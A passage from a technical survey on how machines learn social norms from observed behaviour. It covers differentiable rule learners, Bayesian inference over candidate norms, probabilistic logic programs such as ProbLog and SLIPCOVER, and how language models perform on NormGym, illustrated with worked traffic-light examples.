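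Readable rules make such agents easier to change. In another game, the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. When the game changed so that colour mattered instead of size, Delfosse and colleagues replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the rules. Without retraining, the agent scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for a neural agent. Someone could update a driving agent the same way after the traffic code changes.

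More recently, *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) used weighted rules to pretrain neural agents. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) is closer to learning norms from trajectories, because it fits the weights of predefined rules to expert demonstrations. Its loss is

L(W) = −(sum over steps t of ln π(aₜ | oₜ)),

where π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the weighted rules W give to the expert's action aₜ after observation oₜ. Training therefore makes the experts' actions more likely and all others less likely. Like the rules extracted from trained agents, the result would treat going at a green light no differently from waiting at a red one.

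A better test would be to compare agents trained with and without a norm, as proposed for extracted rules. This would be easier here because both agents could start with the same candidate rules, so a designer could compare their weights rule by rule. None of these studies makes this comparison.

### What rounding loses

People who want to read a norm need definite rules, but a blend can be right when the rules extracted from it are wrong. Suppose training stops while ∂ILP is divided equally between two correct versions of the red-light norm. In one version, `p` means "goes on red" and `forbidden` adds `at_junction`. In the other, `p` means "goes at a junction" and `forbidden` adds `red`. Each of the four clauses has a share of 0.5, so ∂ILP returns all of them:

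```
forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), p(X).
forbidden(X) :- red(X), p(X).
p(X) :- red(X), goes(X).
p(X) :- at_junction(X), goes(X).
```

| Pair | Label | Value in the blend | Result of the four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | permitted | 0 | permitted |
| s2 | permitted | 0.25 | forbidden |
| s3 | permitted | 0.25 | forbidden |
| s4 | forbidden | 1 | forbidden |
| s5 | forbidden | 1 | forbidden |

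With a cut-off of 0.5, the blend classifies all five pairs correctly, but the extracted program forbids going on green because it can combine the first clause with the last. Choosing one clause for each predicate doesn't reliably fix this, since two of the four combinations are also wrong. Further training usually would fix it, because s2 and s3 still add to the loss. Evans and Grefenstette found that, on tasks without wrong labels, the shares settled completely on single clauses unless training got stuck.

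Rounding can also delete a condition that matters. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example from networks of logic gates, which have the same problem. One unit has weights of 0.4 for "A", 0.3 for "B" and 0.3 for "A or B". Its output is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.6 when only B is true, 0.7 when only A is true, and 1 when both are true. This behaviour is closest to "A or B", but rounding to the highest weight gives "A". If A means "the light is red" and B means "a police officer signals stop", the rounded rule omits the officer's signal.

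A threshold can also remove a necessary rule if its share is split between equivalent versions. Jiang and Luo's agent has two versions of the rule for going down, with a combined share of 0.97. A threshold of 0.6 would remove both and leave the agent with no rule for reaching the goal.

Some agents' performance depends heavily on the rule weights. When Delfosse and colleagues set all of NUDGE's weights to 1 in a game about opening chests, the average score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below the 0.57 of random play. This is a harsher change than normal rounding, which would remove the rules with low weights, but it shows that the rules alone did not explain the agent's success.

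Several methods push the weights towards definite values during training. Jiang and Luo did this through the way their agent chooses actions. Suppose going right has a value of 0.3 and the other three actions have 0. The agent divides the remaining 0.7 equally among the four actions, so it goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475. It goes right every time only if the value reaches 1. If the agent instead scaled the values to add up to 1, it would already go right every time, and training would not increase the weight. Jiang and Luo found this design crucial for readable rules.

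*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) moves weights gradually towards whole numbers, because rounding too early can destroy the information that gradient descent needs. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) fixes layers one after another during training, and the loss of accuracy from rounding shrank as it fixed more of them. That loss also depends on the data. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found almost none on images of handwritten digits and similar datasets. But *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that even when rounding loses no accuracy, another choice of gates may perform better.

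High accuracy before rounding is also weak evidence that the rules are right. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) refitted only the weights on rules that published systems had learned, which raised the scores of three systems by 4.35, 3.11 and 0.76 points. A reference model with fitted weights on rules chosen without any search scored 72.24, while the four published systems scored between 57.89 and 67.00. The systems' rules still beat random sets of the same size by at least five points, so the search did help. But a weighted list can predict well even if many of its rules would make no sense as norms. Anyone who wants to publish or enforce the rules should therefore test them again without the weights.

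## Bayesian inference over candidate norms

Most of the systems described so far return one set of rules, and a single violation in the data can make them discard the correct set. Bayesian methods give each candidate norm a probability and revise it after every observation. If a driver runs a red light, the norm of stopping at red lights becomes less probable but is not ruled out. The size of the decrease depends on the observer's assumptions about how often people break norms and how they would behave without them.

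### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior P(N) is the probability that norm N is in force before the observer has seen anything. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour D, calculated once on the assumption that the norm is in force and once on the assumption that it isn't. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the norm given the behaviour:

P(N | D) = P(D | N) P(N) / [P(D | N) P(N) + P(D | not N) P(not N)]

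The arithmetic is simpler with odds, the probability that the norm is in force divided by the probability that it is not. Each observation multiplies the odds by its probability under the norm divided by its probability without the norm.

Suppose an observer gives the red-light norm a prior of 0.05, so the odds are 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. As in the earlier example, a driver who doesn't know the norm waits with probability 0.27. A driver who follows it waits with probability 0.98 and crosses by mistake with probability 0.02. Each wait multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.27 ≈ 3.63. After four waits, the odds are 0.053 × 3.63⁴ ≈ 9.1, and the posterior is 9.1/10.1 ≈ 0.90. If a fifth driver crosses, the odds are multiplied by 0.02/0.73 ≈ 0.027, and the posterior falls to about 0.20.

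The table repeats the calculation with other slip rates.

| Assumed slip rate | After four waits | After four waits and one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The assumed slip rate hardly matters while everyone complies, but it determines how much a violation counts against the norm. It can also determine the long-run conclusion. With a slip rate of 2%, the norm's posterior probability tends towards 1 if fewer than about 26% of drivers cross, and towards 0 if more do. With a slip rate of 10%, the threshold is about 38%. If 30% of drivers cross, two observers who assumed these different rates would eventually become certain of opposite conclusions from the same recording.

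As with the toll bridge, the assumption about how drivers would behave without the norm matters just as much. If cautious drivers would wait 90% of the time anyway, four waits raise the norm's probability only from 0.05 to 0.07.

A prior can also favour short rules, for instance by halving a rule's probability for each extra atom. The rule that forbids everything in the rain has two atoms and the red-light norm has four, so the rain rule starts out four times as probable. Two waits at a red light on a dry day are enough to make the red-light norm more probable. MaxSynth's cost formula ranks programs exactly as this prior would if one label in three were wrong.

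### A community with shared norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* applies Bayesian inference to a simulated community, modelled as a Markov game. A Markov game extends an MDP to several agents, each with its own reward, and the next state depends on all their actions. In the norm-augmented version, each agent also has beliefs about which norms the others follow, and it loses reward when it breaks a norm it believes in.

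The agents gain 1 for each apple they collect and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain and more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Agents can clean the river. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

A simple grammar defines the possible norms. A prohibition consists of an action and a result that the action must not have, such as moving into a cell that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. By combining predicates and thresholds, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan list 68 candidates, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. Each has a prior of 0.05, which does not favour short rules.

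The learner works out the value Q of each action for an agent that follows a given norm, then assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). The agent's slip rate therefore varies with the values of the available actions. Breaking a prohibition lowers an action's value by 1, so in a choice between two otherwise equal actions, one of them forbidden, an agent that follows the norm complies with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.5 for an agent without the norm. Each compliant choice of this kind multiplies the odds that the agent follows the norm by 1.46, and each violation multiplies them by 0.54. Raising the learner's belief from 0.05 to 0.95, the level at which it starts to follow the norm itself, would take 16 such compliant choices.

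The learner also assumes that all the other agents know the same norms and usually follow them. This shared-norms assumption means it can combine evidence from every agent without working out what each one believes. The assumption also helps separate norms from personal habits. If one agent never picks apples in a certain orchard but the others do, their picking counts as evidence against a ban. However, the learner can still mistake a habit or preference that everyone shares for a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the assumption may also be inaccurate, because the other agents may be unsure of the norms themselves. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) uses a related approach, Bayesian theory of mind, to explain how people infer norms, and reports that there is little research on this question.

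### Five norms in 300 steps

In the main experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents, one in each role, who were certain of five norms. One norm prohibited taking apples from someone else's territory, and another prohibited taking them where few others grow. The other three were obligations, including one for cleaners to clean the river and one for farmers to pay the cleaner.

The learner assigned high probability to most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error need millions. The comparison favours the Bayesian learner because it starts with a reasonably accurate model of the environment and a list of candidates that includes the five correct norms. The exception was the farmers' obligation to pay the cleaner, in which the learner's average belief was only 0.4 at the end. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the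 learner tended to infer that no such obligation existed.

The learner also adopted many false norms. In the table, recall is the share of the five real norms that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were real. The last column is an estimate from these two averages.

| Steps observed | Recall | Precision | False norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | about 1 |
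| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | about 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | about 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | about 9 |

More observations therefore produced more false norms, the reverse of what Baert found with constraint inference. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision fell to 0.06, which again means about nine false norms.

The learner inferred some false norms because the agents happened to avoid certain states. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it seldom became that dirty and nobody broke the supposed ban. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

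Others came from overlapping candidates. A ban on moving when pollution exceeds 30% implies a ban on moving when it exceeds 40%, so evidence for one also looks like evidence for the other. A learner could resolve this by comparing whole sets of norms, but 68 candidates form 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead use a mean-field approximation, updating each norm separately as if it were the only one.

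A traffic example shows what the approximation loses. Norm A bans running a red light, and norm B bans running one only in the rain. Each has a prior of 0.05. Four drivers wait at a red light in the rain, and then four wait at one on a dry day.

| | Belief in A | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate updates, after four rainy waits | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Joint update, after four rainy waits | 0.49 | 0.49 |
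| Separate updates, after four more dry waits | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Joint update, after four more dry waits | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Only A can explain why drivers wait on dry days. Once A explains all the observed behaviour without B, the joint update returns B's probability almost to its prior. The separate updates never make this correction, so the learner ends up with a redundant norm.

### When newcomers replace old members

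Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms survive as a population changes. They used six agents, two in each role, and replaced each agent at the end of its lifespan with a newcomer that gave every norm a probability of 0.05. The lifespans overlapped, so newcomers always had older agents to watch.

A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn from.

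The way these agents handled uncertainty made the problem worse. Every ten steps, an agent drew a new random set of norms to follow, and was more likely to draw the norms it considered more probable. If an obligation dropped out of the set, the agent abandoned the task. An agent that is 80% sure of an obligation would finish a task spanning three draws 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. Other agents would then see frequent failures and lower their belief in the obligation.

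In a final experiment, three agents started without any norms. They tried out candidates, treated each other's trials as evidence, and came to agree on some of them. Many were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east, which emerged in six of 13 runs. (The paper prints this frequency as 0.46%, but this must be a fraction, since one run out of 13 is already 8%.) The first agent to believe in this ban was mistaken, since no other agent followed it. Once all three believed in it and complied, it arguably was a shared standard, so learners that watch each other can create the norms they are trying to detect.

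### Sanctions as evidence

The agents in these experiments never punish each other, so the learner relies only on their behaviour. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) use both behaviour and sanctions in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. Their agents travel through a network of 35 places. A norm may require or forbid visiting a place, going there directly from another place, or going there at any time after visiting another place. The learner compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms.

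For behaviour, the learner assumes a compliance rate. Suppose a traveller has two equally good routes, a candidate norm forbids one of them, and the compliance rate is 99%. Compliant travellers take the legal route, and the remaining 1% choose at random. The probability of taking the legal route is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 under the norm and 0.5 without it, so seeing someone take it almost doubles the norm's odds. Seeing someone take the forbidden route divides them by 100. A ban on one route and an obligation to take the other would always have the same odds, so the learner could not distinguish them however many of these journeys it observed.

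For sanctions, the learner needs three more probabilities. In the experiments, other agents notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, and each step has a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to norms. A punishment therefore follows about 98% of violations but only 1% of other steps. When a candidate norm classifies a step as a violation, the candidate's odds rise 98-fold if someone punishes the step and fall 50-fold if nobody does.

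These numbers would be unrealistic for a road. If police punished one red-light runner in 20, a punishment would multiply the odds by about 6, and an unpunished crossing would reduce them by only 5%. Such small reductions compound, though, so even if the community in NormGym had punished only one violation in 20, the 173 unpunished moves that GPT-5.6 Sol disregarded should have divided the odds of its false hypothesis by about 7,000.

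Cranefield and colleagues judged the learned norms by the journeys they produced. Seven norms were in force, and the learner followed the 18 or so candidates with the highest odds. When 1% of travellers ignored the norms, 65% of the learner's planned journeys were compliant after 20 observations, and the learner allowed 96% of all compliant journeys. When 30% ignored the norms, these figures were 67% and 85%. Two earlier methods allowed at most about 5% of compliant journeys.

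About a third of the learner's journeys still broke a norm. At the lower violation rate, 63% already complied after a single observation, so further observations did little to prevent violations and mainly removed unnecessary restrictions.

### Candidates that nobody has listed

A fixed list limits the learner to norms that someone thought of in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. The observed agent is a simulated robot arm that sorts coloured blocks into three zones. The prior gives "no norm" a probability of 0.5 and favours short conditions and general terms such as "any colour".

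Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) searches this space without listing every norm in it. It starts with a random norm, replaces a random part, and keeps the change with a probability that is higher if the new norm explains the observations better or has a higher prior.

The grammar includes permissions that override other norms, so it can express exceptions like the police signal in s6. In the test, after a red block went into zone 1, the next block had to go into zone 2, but square blocks were also permitted in zone 3. When the robot ignored the norm in less than 25% of its runs, the correct norm or an equivalent one had the highest posterior. At higher rates, the "no norm" hypothesis sometimes had a higher posterior. The learner had the true rate in every test, but an observer of a real community would not know it.

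Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten searches in parallel to check whether they converged. A statistic that should fall towards 1 rose from 1.05 to 1.24, so the searches had not settled on a common distribution. The searches could still find a good norm, but how often a norm appeared did not reliably indicate its probability.

*MetaBayes* (Muggleton, Lin and colleagues) applies Bayesian inference to whole logic programs. It extends Metagol by sampling many programs that fit the examples, weighting each by its prior, and averaging their predictions on new cases using these weights. The red-light norm and the program about blue cars and rain both fit the five traffic pairs, and each has four atoms. If the prior were based on length and the sample contained no other programs, each would have a posterior of 0.5. MetaBayes would then give a probability of 0.5 that a silver car may not run a red light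 on a dry day. Popper's output, by contrast, does not show that the data fit both programs.

MetaBayes does not tolerate slips, because a program's likelihood is 1 if it fits every example and 0 otherwise. In a test on 200 small grammars, it was significantly more accurate than a version that uses only the single best program, but only when the prior included the size of the correct answer. With 1,000 sampled programs, it also took about 30 times as long as that version.

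### Reprimands and clinic protocols

A person can also tell a learner directly that an action is forbidden. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns from reprimands such as "No Baxter, that's mine!" It treats each one as an example of a forbidden action and searches for rules in much the same way as an ILP system. One possible rule is:

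`forbid(trash,O) :- ownedBy(O,A), isAgent(A).`

The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer who owns what, not which norms exist. Suppose it assigns independent probabilities of 30% to Alexis owning a wallet and 20% to Blake owning it, and its only rule is not to throw away owned objects. The probability that throwing away the wallet is forbidden is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If someone stops the robot from doing so, the probability that Alexis is an owner rises to 0.30/0.44 ≈ 0.68.

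This inference assumes that the robot already knows all the relevant norms, but a reprimand could also mean it has not learned one yet. Tan and colleagues note that a prior over rules would let the robot weigh both explanations, but they had no principled way to choose the prior. So their robot learns new rules only when more than 10% of its instructions conflict with the rules it has.

In simulations with 20 blocks and three norms, the learned rules were 99.5% accurate when people had labelled every block, 94.5% when they had labelled half, and 78.7% when they had labelled a quarter. Predicting that everything is allowed would be 58.3% accurate. With few labels or uncertain ownership, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones but still predicted most permissions correctly.

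Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to prevent useless norms like the ban on facing east. They simulated doctors at a vertigo clinic who had to learn two protocols: using three standard diagnostic tests and attending regular teaching sessions. Each experiment mixed these with six false candidates drawn from a pool of 30. The agents updated their beliefs as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's did, but every 100 steps they also tried out norms and adjusted their beliefs based on the results.

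After 5,000 steps, the average beliefs in the two protocols were 0.87 and 0.80, the highest of all the candidates. The simulation rewarded agents for following these protocols and penalised them for breaking them, so trying out a norm nearly revealed whether it was real. In a real clinic, a doctor could also benefit from a habit that is not a norm, or lose time following a real norm and gain nothing. It is also unclear whether the reported values are probabilities, because the printed update formula makes beliefs sum to 1, and these two alone sum to more than that.

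The table compares how many candidates each method considered and whether it used sanctions.

| Study | Candidate norms | Sanctions as evidence | Number considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Prohibitions and obligations from a list | No | 68, updated separately |
| Cranefield and colleagues | Six types of rule about routes | Yes | 1,932, each compared with "no norm" |
| Cranefield and Dhiman | One or two norms from a grammar | Not in the robot test | No fixed limit; ten searches of 4,800 steps |
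| Tan and colleagues | Prohibitions on the robot's own actions | Yes, as spoken corrections | No list; tested with three norms |
| Li, Petruchik and colleagues | Clinic protocols and false alternatives | Yes, through rewards and penalties | 8 per experiment |
| Muggleton and colleagues | Whole logic programs | No | Up to 1,000 sampled programs |

Methods that consider many candidate norms either score each norm separately or sample whole programs. Separate scoring can handle thousands of candidates, but it ignores how norms interact and so lets redundant ones through. Sampling whole programs avoids this problem but takes far more computation and may miss the correct program.

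### How language models use the same evidence

Recent NormGym results show how far language models are from Bayesian learners. Li and colleagues tracked whether each model's stated belief about the hidden norm was correct. Beliefs improved most after the model's own violations, less after it saw others punished, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 of 200 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and their own mistakes.

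Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose compliant actions and judge the actions of others, but this raised its success rate on unfamiliar norms only from 0% to 13.7%. Its beliefs still barely changed in response to other agents' behaviour.

They did not test a Bayesian learner. One would probably make better use of compliant behaviour, and NormGym suits its assumptions because the norms never change and every violation draws an immediate sanction. But someone would have to write a grammar that covers all 50 norms, including zigzag queues and the order in which people take seats. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply the prior over norms. A language model could then propose candidate norms for an unfamiliar community, and Bayesian updates could adjust their probabilities based on how its members behave.

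Even this combination would need a way to tell an agent's personal norms from its society's. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes methods that use frequency to separate what agents commonly do from what they explicitly reinforce. It suggests that Bayesian updating could help a single agent infer society's norms from past observations, but most existing approaches depend on interaction among many agents.

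## Rules that hold with a probability

A Bayesian learner's posterior gives the probability that a norm exists. A number attached to a norm can also be the rate at which agents comply with it, or its weight when it conflicts with another norm. Probabilistic logic programs can express both the probability that a norm exists and the compliance rate, but they use the same notation for both.

### One number, three meanings

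Suppose that 60% of drivers stop at a certain red light late at night. The police fine those who don't, so a learner whose data include the fines assigns a 99% probability to the norm that drivers must stop. Drivers must also make way for ambulances, even if that means crossing on red, so the ambulance norm takes priority over the stopping norm. The learner's data include few ambulances, so it assigns the ambulance norm a probability of only 80%.

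A self-driving car must decide whether to wait at the light. Waiting carries a penalty of 2, and running the light carries a penalty of 3 if the norm exists and none otherwise. If the norm exists with probability 0.99, running the light has an expected penalty of 2.97, so the car waits. If the car mistakes the compliance rate of 0.6 for the probability that the norm exists, the expected penalty falls to 1.8 and it runs the light. If it mistakes its confidence in a norm for the norm's importance, it ranks the red-light norm (0.99) above the norm of giving way to ambulances (0.80), and so it stays at the light and blocks an ambulance.

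### Possible worlds in ProbLog

Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, describe ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. Suppose a red light makes a driver stop with probability 0.9 and a pedestrian does so with probability 0.5:

```
0.9::heeds_light.
0.5::heeds_pedestrian.
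stops :- red, heeds_light.
stops :- pedestrian, heeds_pedestrian.
```

Under the distribution semantics, which Sato introduced in 1995, each probabilistic fact is independently true or false. Every combination of these choices, together with the rules, produces one possible world. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its choices. If the light is red and a pedestrian is present, there are four worlds:

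| Heeds the light | Heeds the pedestrian | Probability | Driver stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | yes |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | no |

The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true, so the driver stops with probability 0.95.

This result assumes that heeding lights and heeding pedestrians are independent. If everyone who heeds pedestrians also heeds lights, the pedestrian makes no difference and the answer is 0.9. If everyone who ignores the light heeds the pedestrian, the answer is 1. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 only place the answer between 0.9 and 1. *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-Statistical Modeling* (2011) contrasts approaches that define a single distribution, as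 ProbLog does, with older ones that treat probabilities as constraints and may leave a range of possible answers.

A rule with variables can apply more than once in the same situation. Suppose there is no traffic light, but two pedestrians are waiting, and the rule that drivers stop for a pedestrian holds with probability 0.5. Under the standard semantics, the rule holds or fails independently for each pedestrian, so the driver stops with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Logic Programs by Searching the Clause Space* (Bellodi and Riguzzi, 2013) also uses a version that takes less computation, in which the rule holds or fails for all pedestrians together, so the probability is 0.5. The standard semantics suits drivers who may overlook each pedestrian separately, while the simpler version suits drivers who either care about pedestrians or don't.

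The same choice determines whether a probability measures how often drivers comply with a norm or how confident we are that the norm exists. The statement `0.9::heeds_light(D) :- driver(D).` gives each driver a separate fact, so ten drivers all stop at a red light with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. With a single fact `0.9::norm_exists.` and the rule that every driver stops on red if the norm exists, all ten stop with probability 0.9. Seeing one driver stop then makes it certain that the next will, whereas in the first program it doesn't change the probability that the next will. A realistic program needs both facts, so that a driver stops if the norm exists and the driver heeds it.

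A user could instead write the norm as a constraint that excludes violations. According to *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), enforcing a constraint means calculating probabilities given that it holds. In the example, this removes the world in which the driver doesn't stop and divides the other probabilities by 0.95. Such a program can guide a car that must comply, but it cannot describe traffic in which some drivers violate the norm. *Nonground Abductive Logic Programming with Probabilistic Integrity Constraints* (2021) attaches probabilities to the constraints themselves and notes that a system may learn such constraints from data.

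### Learning the numbers

*Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming* distinguishes parameter learning, in which the user supplies the rules and the system finds their probabilities, from structure learning, in which the system finds both. Parameter learning would only require counting if the log recorded every fact, but a camera can record that a driver stopped without recording whether the driver stopped for the light or the pedestrian.

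Expectation maximisation (EM) handles missing facts by alternating between estimating them and updating the probabilities. Suppose 100 drivers meet both a red light and a pedestrian, and 95 stop. Another 100 meet only a pedestrian, and 50 stop. The learner starts by guessing 0.5 for both probabilities.

1. **Expectation.** Under this guess, a driver who meets both stops with probability 0.75. A driver who stopped was therefore heeding the light with probability 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67, so the 95 stops count as about 63 drivers who heeded it. By the same calculation, they count as about 63 who heeded the pedestrian.
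2. **Maximisation.** The new estimate for the light is 63/100 = 0.63. For pedestrians it is (63 + 50)/200 ≈ 0.57.

Repeating these steps moves the estimates towards 0.9 and 0.5. Without the second group of drivers, EM starting from the same guess would end at 0.78 for both, because 1 − 0.22² is also 0.95. The program would then predict the recorded behaviour perfectly, but it would understate how often drivers obey the light.

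Calculating the probabilities takes the most computation. The number of worlds doubles with each probabilistic fact, so 30 facts produce more than a billion. Fierens and colleagues avoid listing the worlds by translating the program into a logical formula and compiling it into a circuit that gives the probabilities quickly. Their learning algorithm, LFI-ProbLog, compiles one circuit per training example and reuses it in every round of EM. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the formula's treewidth, a measure of how interconnected its parts are. A log in which every car affects every other car would therefore take much longer to process than one with isolated junctions.

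### Learning the rules

Bellodi and Riguzzi's system SLIPCOVER learns both rules and probabilities. It takes an example, collects the facts connected to it, and builds candidate rules by adding these facts as conditions one at a time. For each candidate, it runs EM to find the best probability and calculates the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the labels' probability under the rule. It uses beam search, keeping a limited number of the best candidates at each step. It then tries adding the best rules to the program in order and keeps each one that raises the log-likelihood.

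Bellodi and Riguzzi tested SLIPCOVER on five datasets. One rule it learned from 364 records of HIV mutations was that a virus with mutation 219EQ also has 70R with probability 0.95. In predicting which of 188 chemical compounds cause mutations, SLIPCOVER achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for Aleph. However, SLIPCOVER took 20.9 hours and Aleph took 0.002 hours. The comparison also put Aleph at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Bellodi and Riguzzi gave all its rules a probability of 0.5. On the dataset closest to social behaviour, which concerns who advises whom in a computer science department, SLIPCOVER scored 0.13 and Aleph 0.07, so neither predicted the relationships well.

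ProbFOIL+, which De Raedt, Dries and colleagues present in *Inducing Probabilistic Relational Rules from Probabilistic Examples*, also accepts examples with uncertain labels. Suppose an annotator is 80% sure that a driver broke a norm, and the learned rules predict 0.9. ProbFOIL+ counts 0.8 of this example as a true positive and 0.1 as a false positive. It builds a rule by starting with no conditions and adding the ones that most improve a noise-resistant version of precision. To set the rule's probability, it tries only the values at which the program's prediction for some example exactly matches that example's label. This takes much less computation than running EM for every candidate.

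De Raedt and colleagues tested ProbFOIL+ on 10,567 facts about sport that NELL, a program that reads web pages, had collected with confidence scores. One learned rule is that, with probability 0.91, an athlete plays the sport their team plays. ProbFOIL+ had higher precision on all five relations tested than an ordinary ILP approach that treated facts with scores above 0.75 as true. The difference was smallest for the sport an athlete plays (96% compared with 94%) and largest for the league (97% compared with 81%).

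For learning norms, rules with probabilities have a drawback that these scores don't reveal. Suppose the police wave through one in ten of the cars that cross on red, and the vocabulary has no predicate for the police signal. Both systems could then learn

`0.9::forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), red(X), goes(X).`

A rule that forbids crossing with probability 0.9 fits the labels well, since nine of the ten crossings are violations and one is legal. The 0.9 reflects the lack of a predicate that would distinguish the legal crossing, but a reader could easily mistake it for a compliance rate or for doubt about the norm. The first version of Popper would find no rule that fits, so the user would at least learn that something is missing.

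### When the facts are uncertain

Probabilities can also express uncertainty about what an image shows. If an image classifier outputs `0.8::red(s4)` and `0.95::at_junction(s4)`, and the car certainly goes, the red-light norm makes s4 forbidden with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The uncertainty comes only from the classifier, because the norm itself is certain here. As in ∂ILP, the classifier's values need no threshold. An ordinary ILP system with a threshold of 0.9 would discard the red light and miss the violation.

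*Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024) replaces Popper's Prolog test with Scallop, a system that reasons with uncertain facts. The resulting system, Propper, calculates the probability that each hypothesis gives each example and compares it with the example's label. It also allows a hypothesis a few errors before discarding its generalisations.

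In one experiment with 1,728 images, Propper learned to recognise a person next to a car, using uncertain facts from an object detector. With eight positive and eight negative images as examples, it reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.947. Popper scored between 0.320 and 0.596, depending on the threshold. Even at its best threshold, Popper learned no program in one of five runs.

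One of Propper's programs classified the test images perfectly, but it requires the person to be "on" the car. The detector's location data probably made "on" a good substitute for "next to". The substitution is harmless for classifying images, but a norm against standing on cars is very different from one against standing next to them.

Propper's calculations are also only approximate. Propper combines two ways of reaching a conclusion by adding their probabilities and capping the sum at 1, so the driver facing a red light and a pedestrian would stop with probability 1 instead of 0.95. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (2024) warns that methods based on fuzzy logic can give different answers for logically equivalent formulas. Propper's formula has a related problem, because it gives "A or A" a probability of 1 when A alone has a probability of 0.5. Propper's learned rules have no probabilities of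 their own, and Hillerström and Burghouts say a fully probabilistic system would need them.

Exact calculation doesn't solve every problem with uncertain perception either. If three video frames each show a red light with probability 0.8, treating them as independent gives a probability of 0.992 that at least one is right. But if fog blurs all three, the second and third frames add little evidence.

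### Players, pedestrians and ships

Two related systems have learned from recordings of agents. CPT-L (Thon, Landwehr and De Raedt, 2010, *Stochastic relational processes*) models how a situation changes from one step to the next. WOLED (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2021, *Online Learning Probabilistic Event Calculus Theories in Answer Set Programming*) recognises activities in a stream of events. The table compares them with the other systems, based on the experiments in the cited papers.

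| System | Learns rules | Learns numbers | Tested on | Recordings of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFI-ProbLog | no | probabilities | simulated social networks, web pages | no |
| SLIPCOVER | yes | probabilities | medical and chemical data, web pages, a university department | no |
| ProbFOIL+ | yes | probabilities | artificial data, facts about sport | no |
| Propper | yes | none | satellite and everyday images | no |
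| CPT-L | no | probabilities | an online game, chat rooms | yes |
| WOLED | yes | weights | videos of people, ship and vehicle tracks | yes |

Thon and colleagues recorded the online strategy game Travian, in which players conquer cities and form alliances, once a day for three months. The server had about 25,000 active players. They wrote the rules by hand and used EM to learn the probabilities. According to one rule, a player who attacked someone yesterday attacks a given city of the same person today with probability 0.039. They tested their method, CPT-L, on 90 short sequences by predicting whether two alliances were wings of the same larger group. It was right in 82% of cases, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer.

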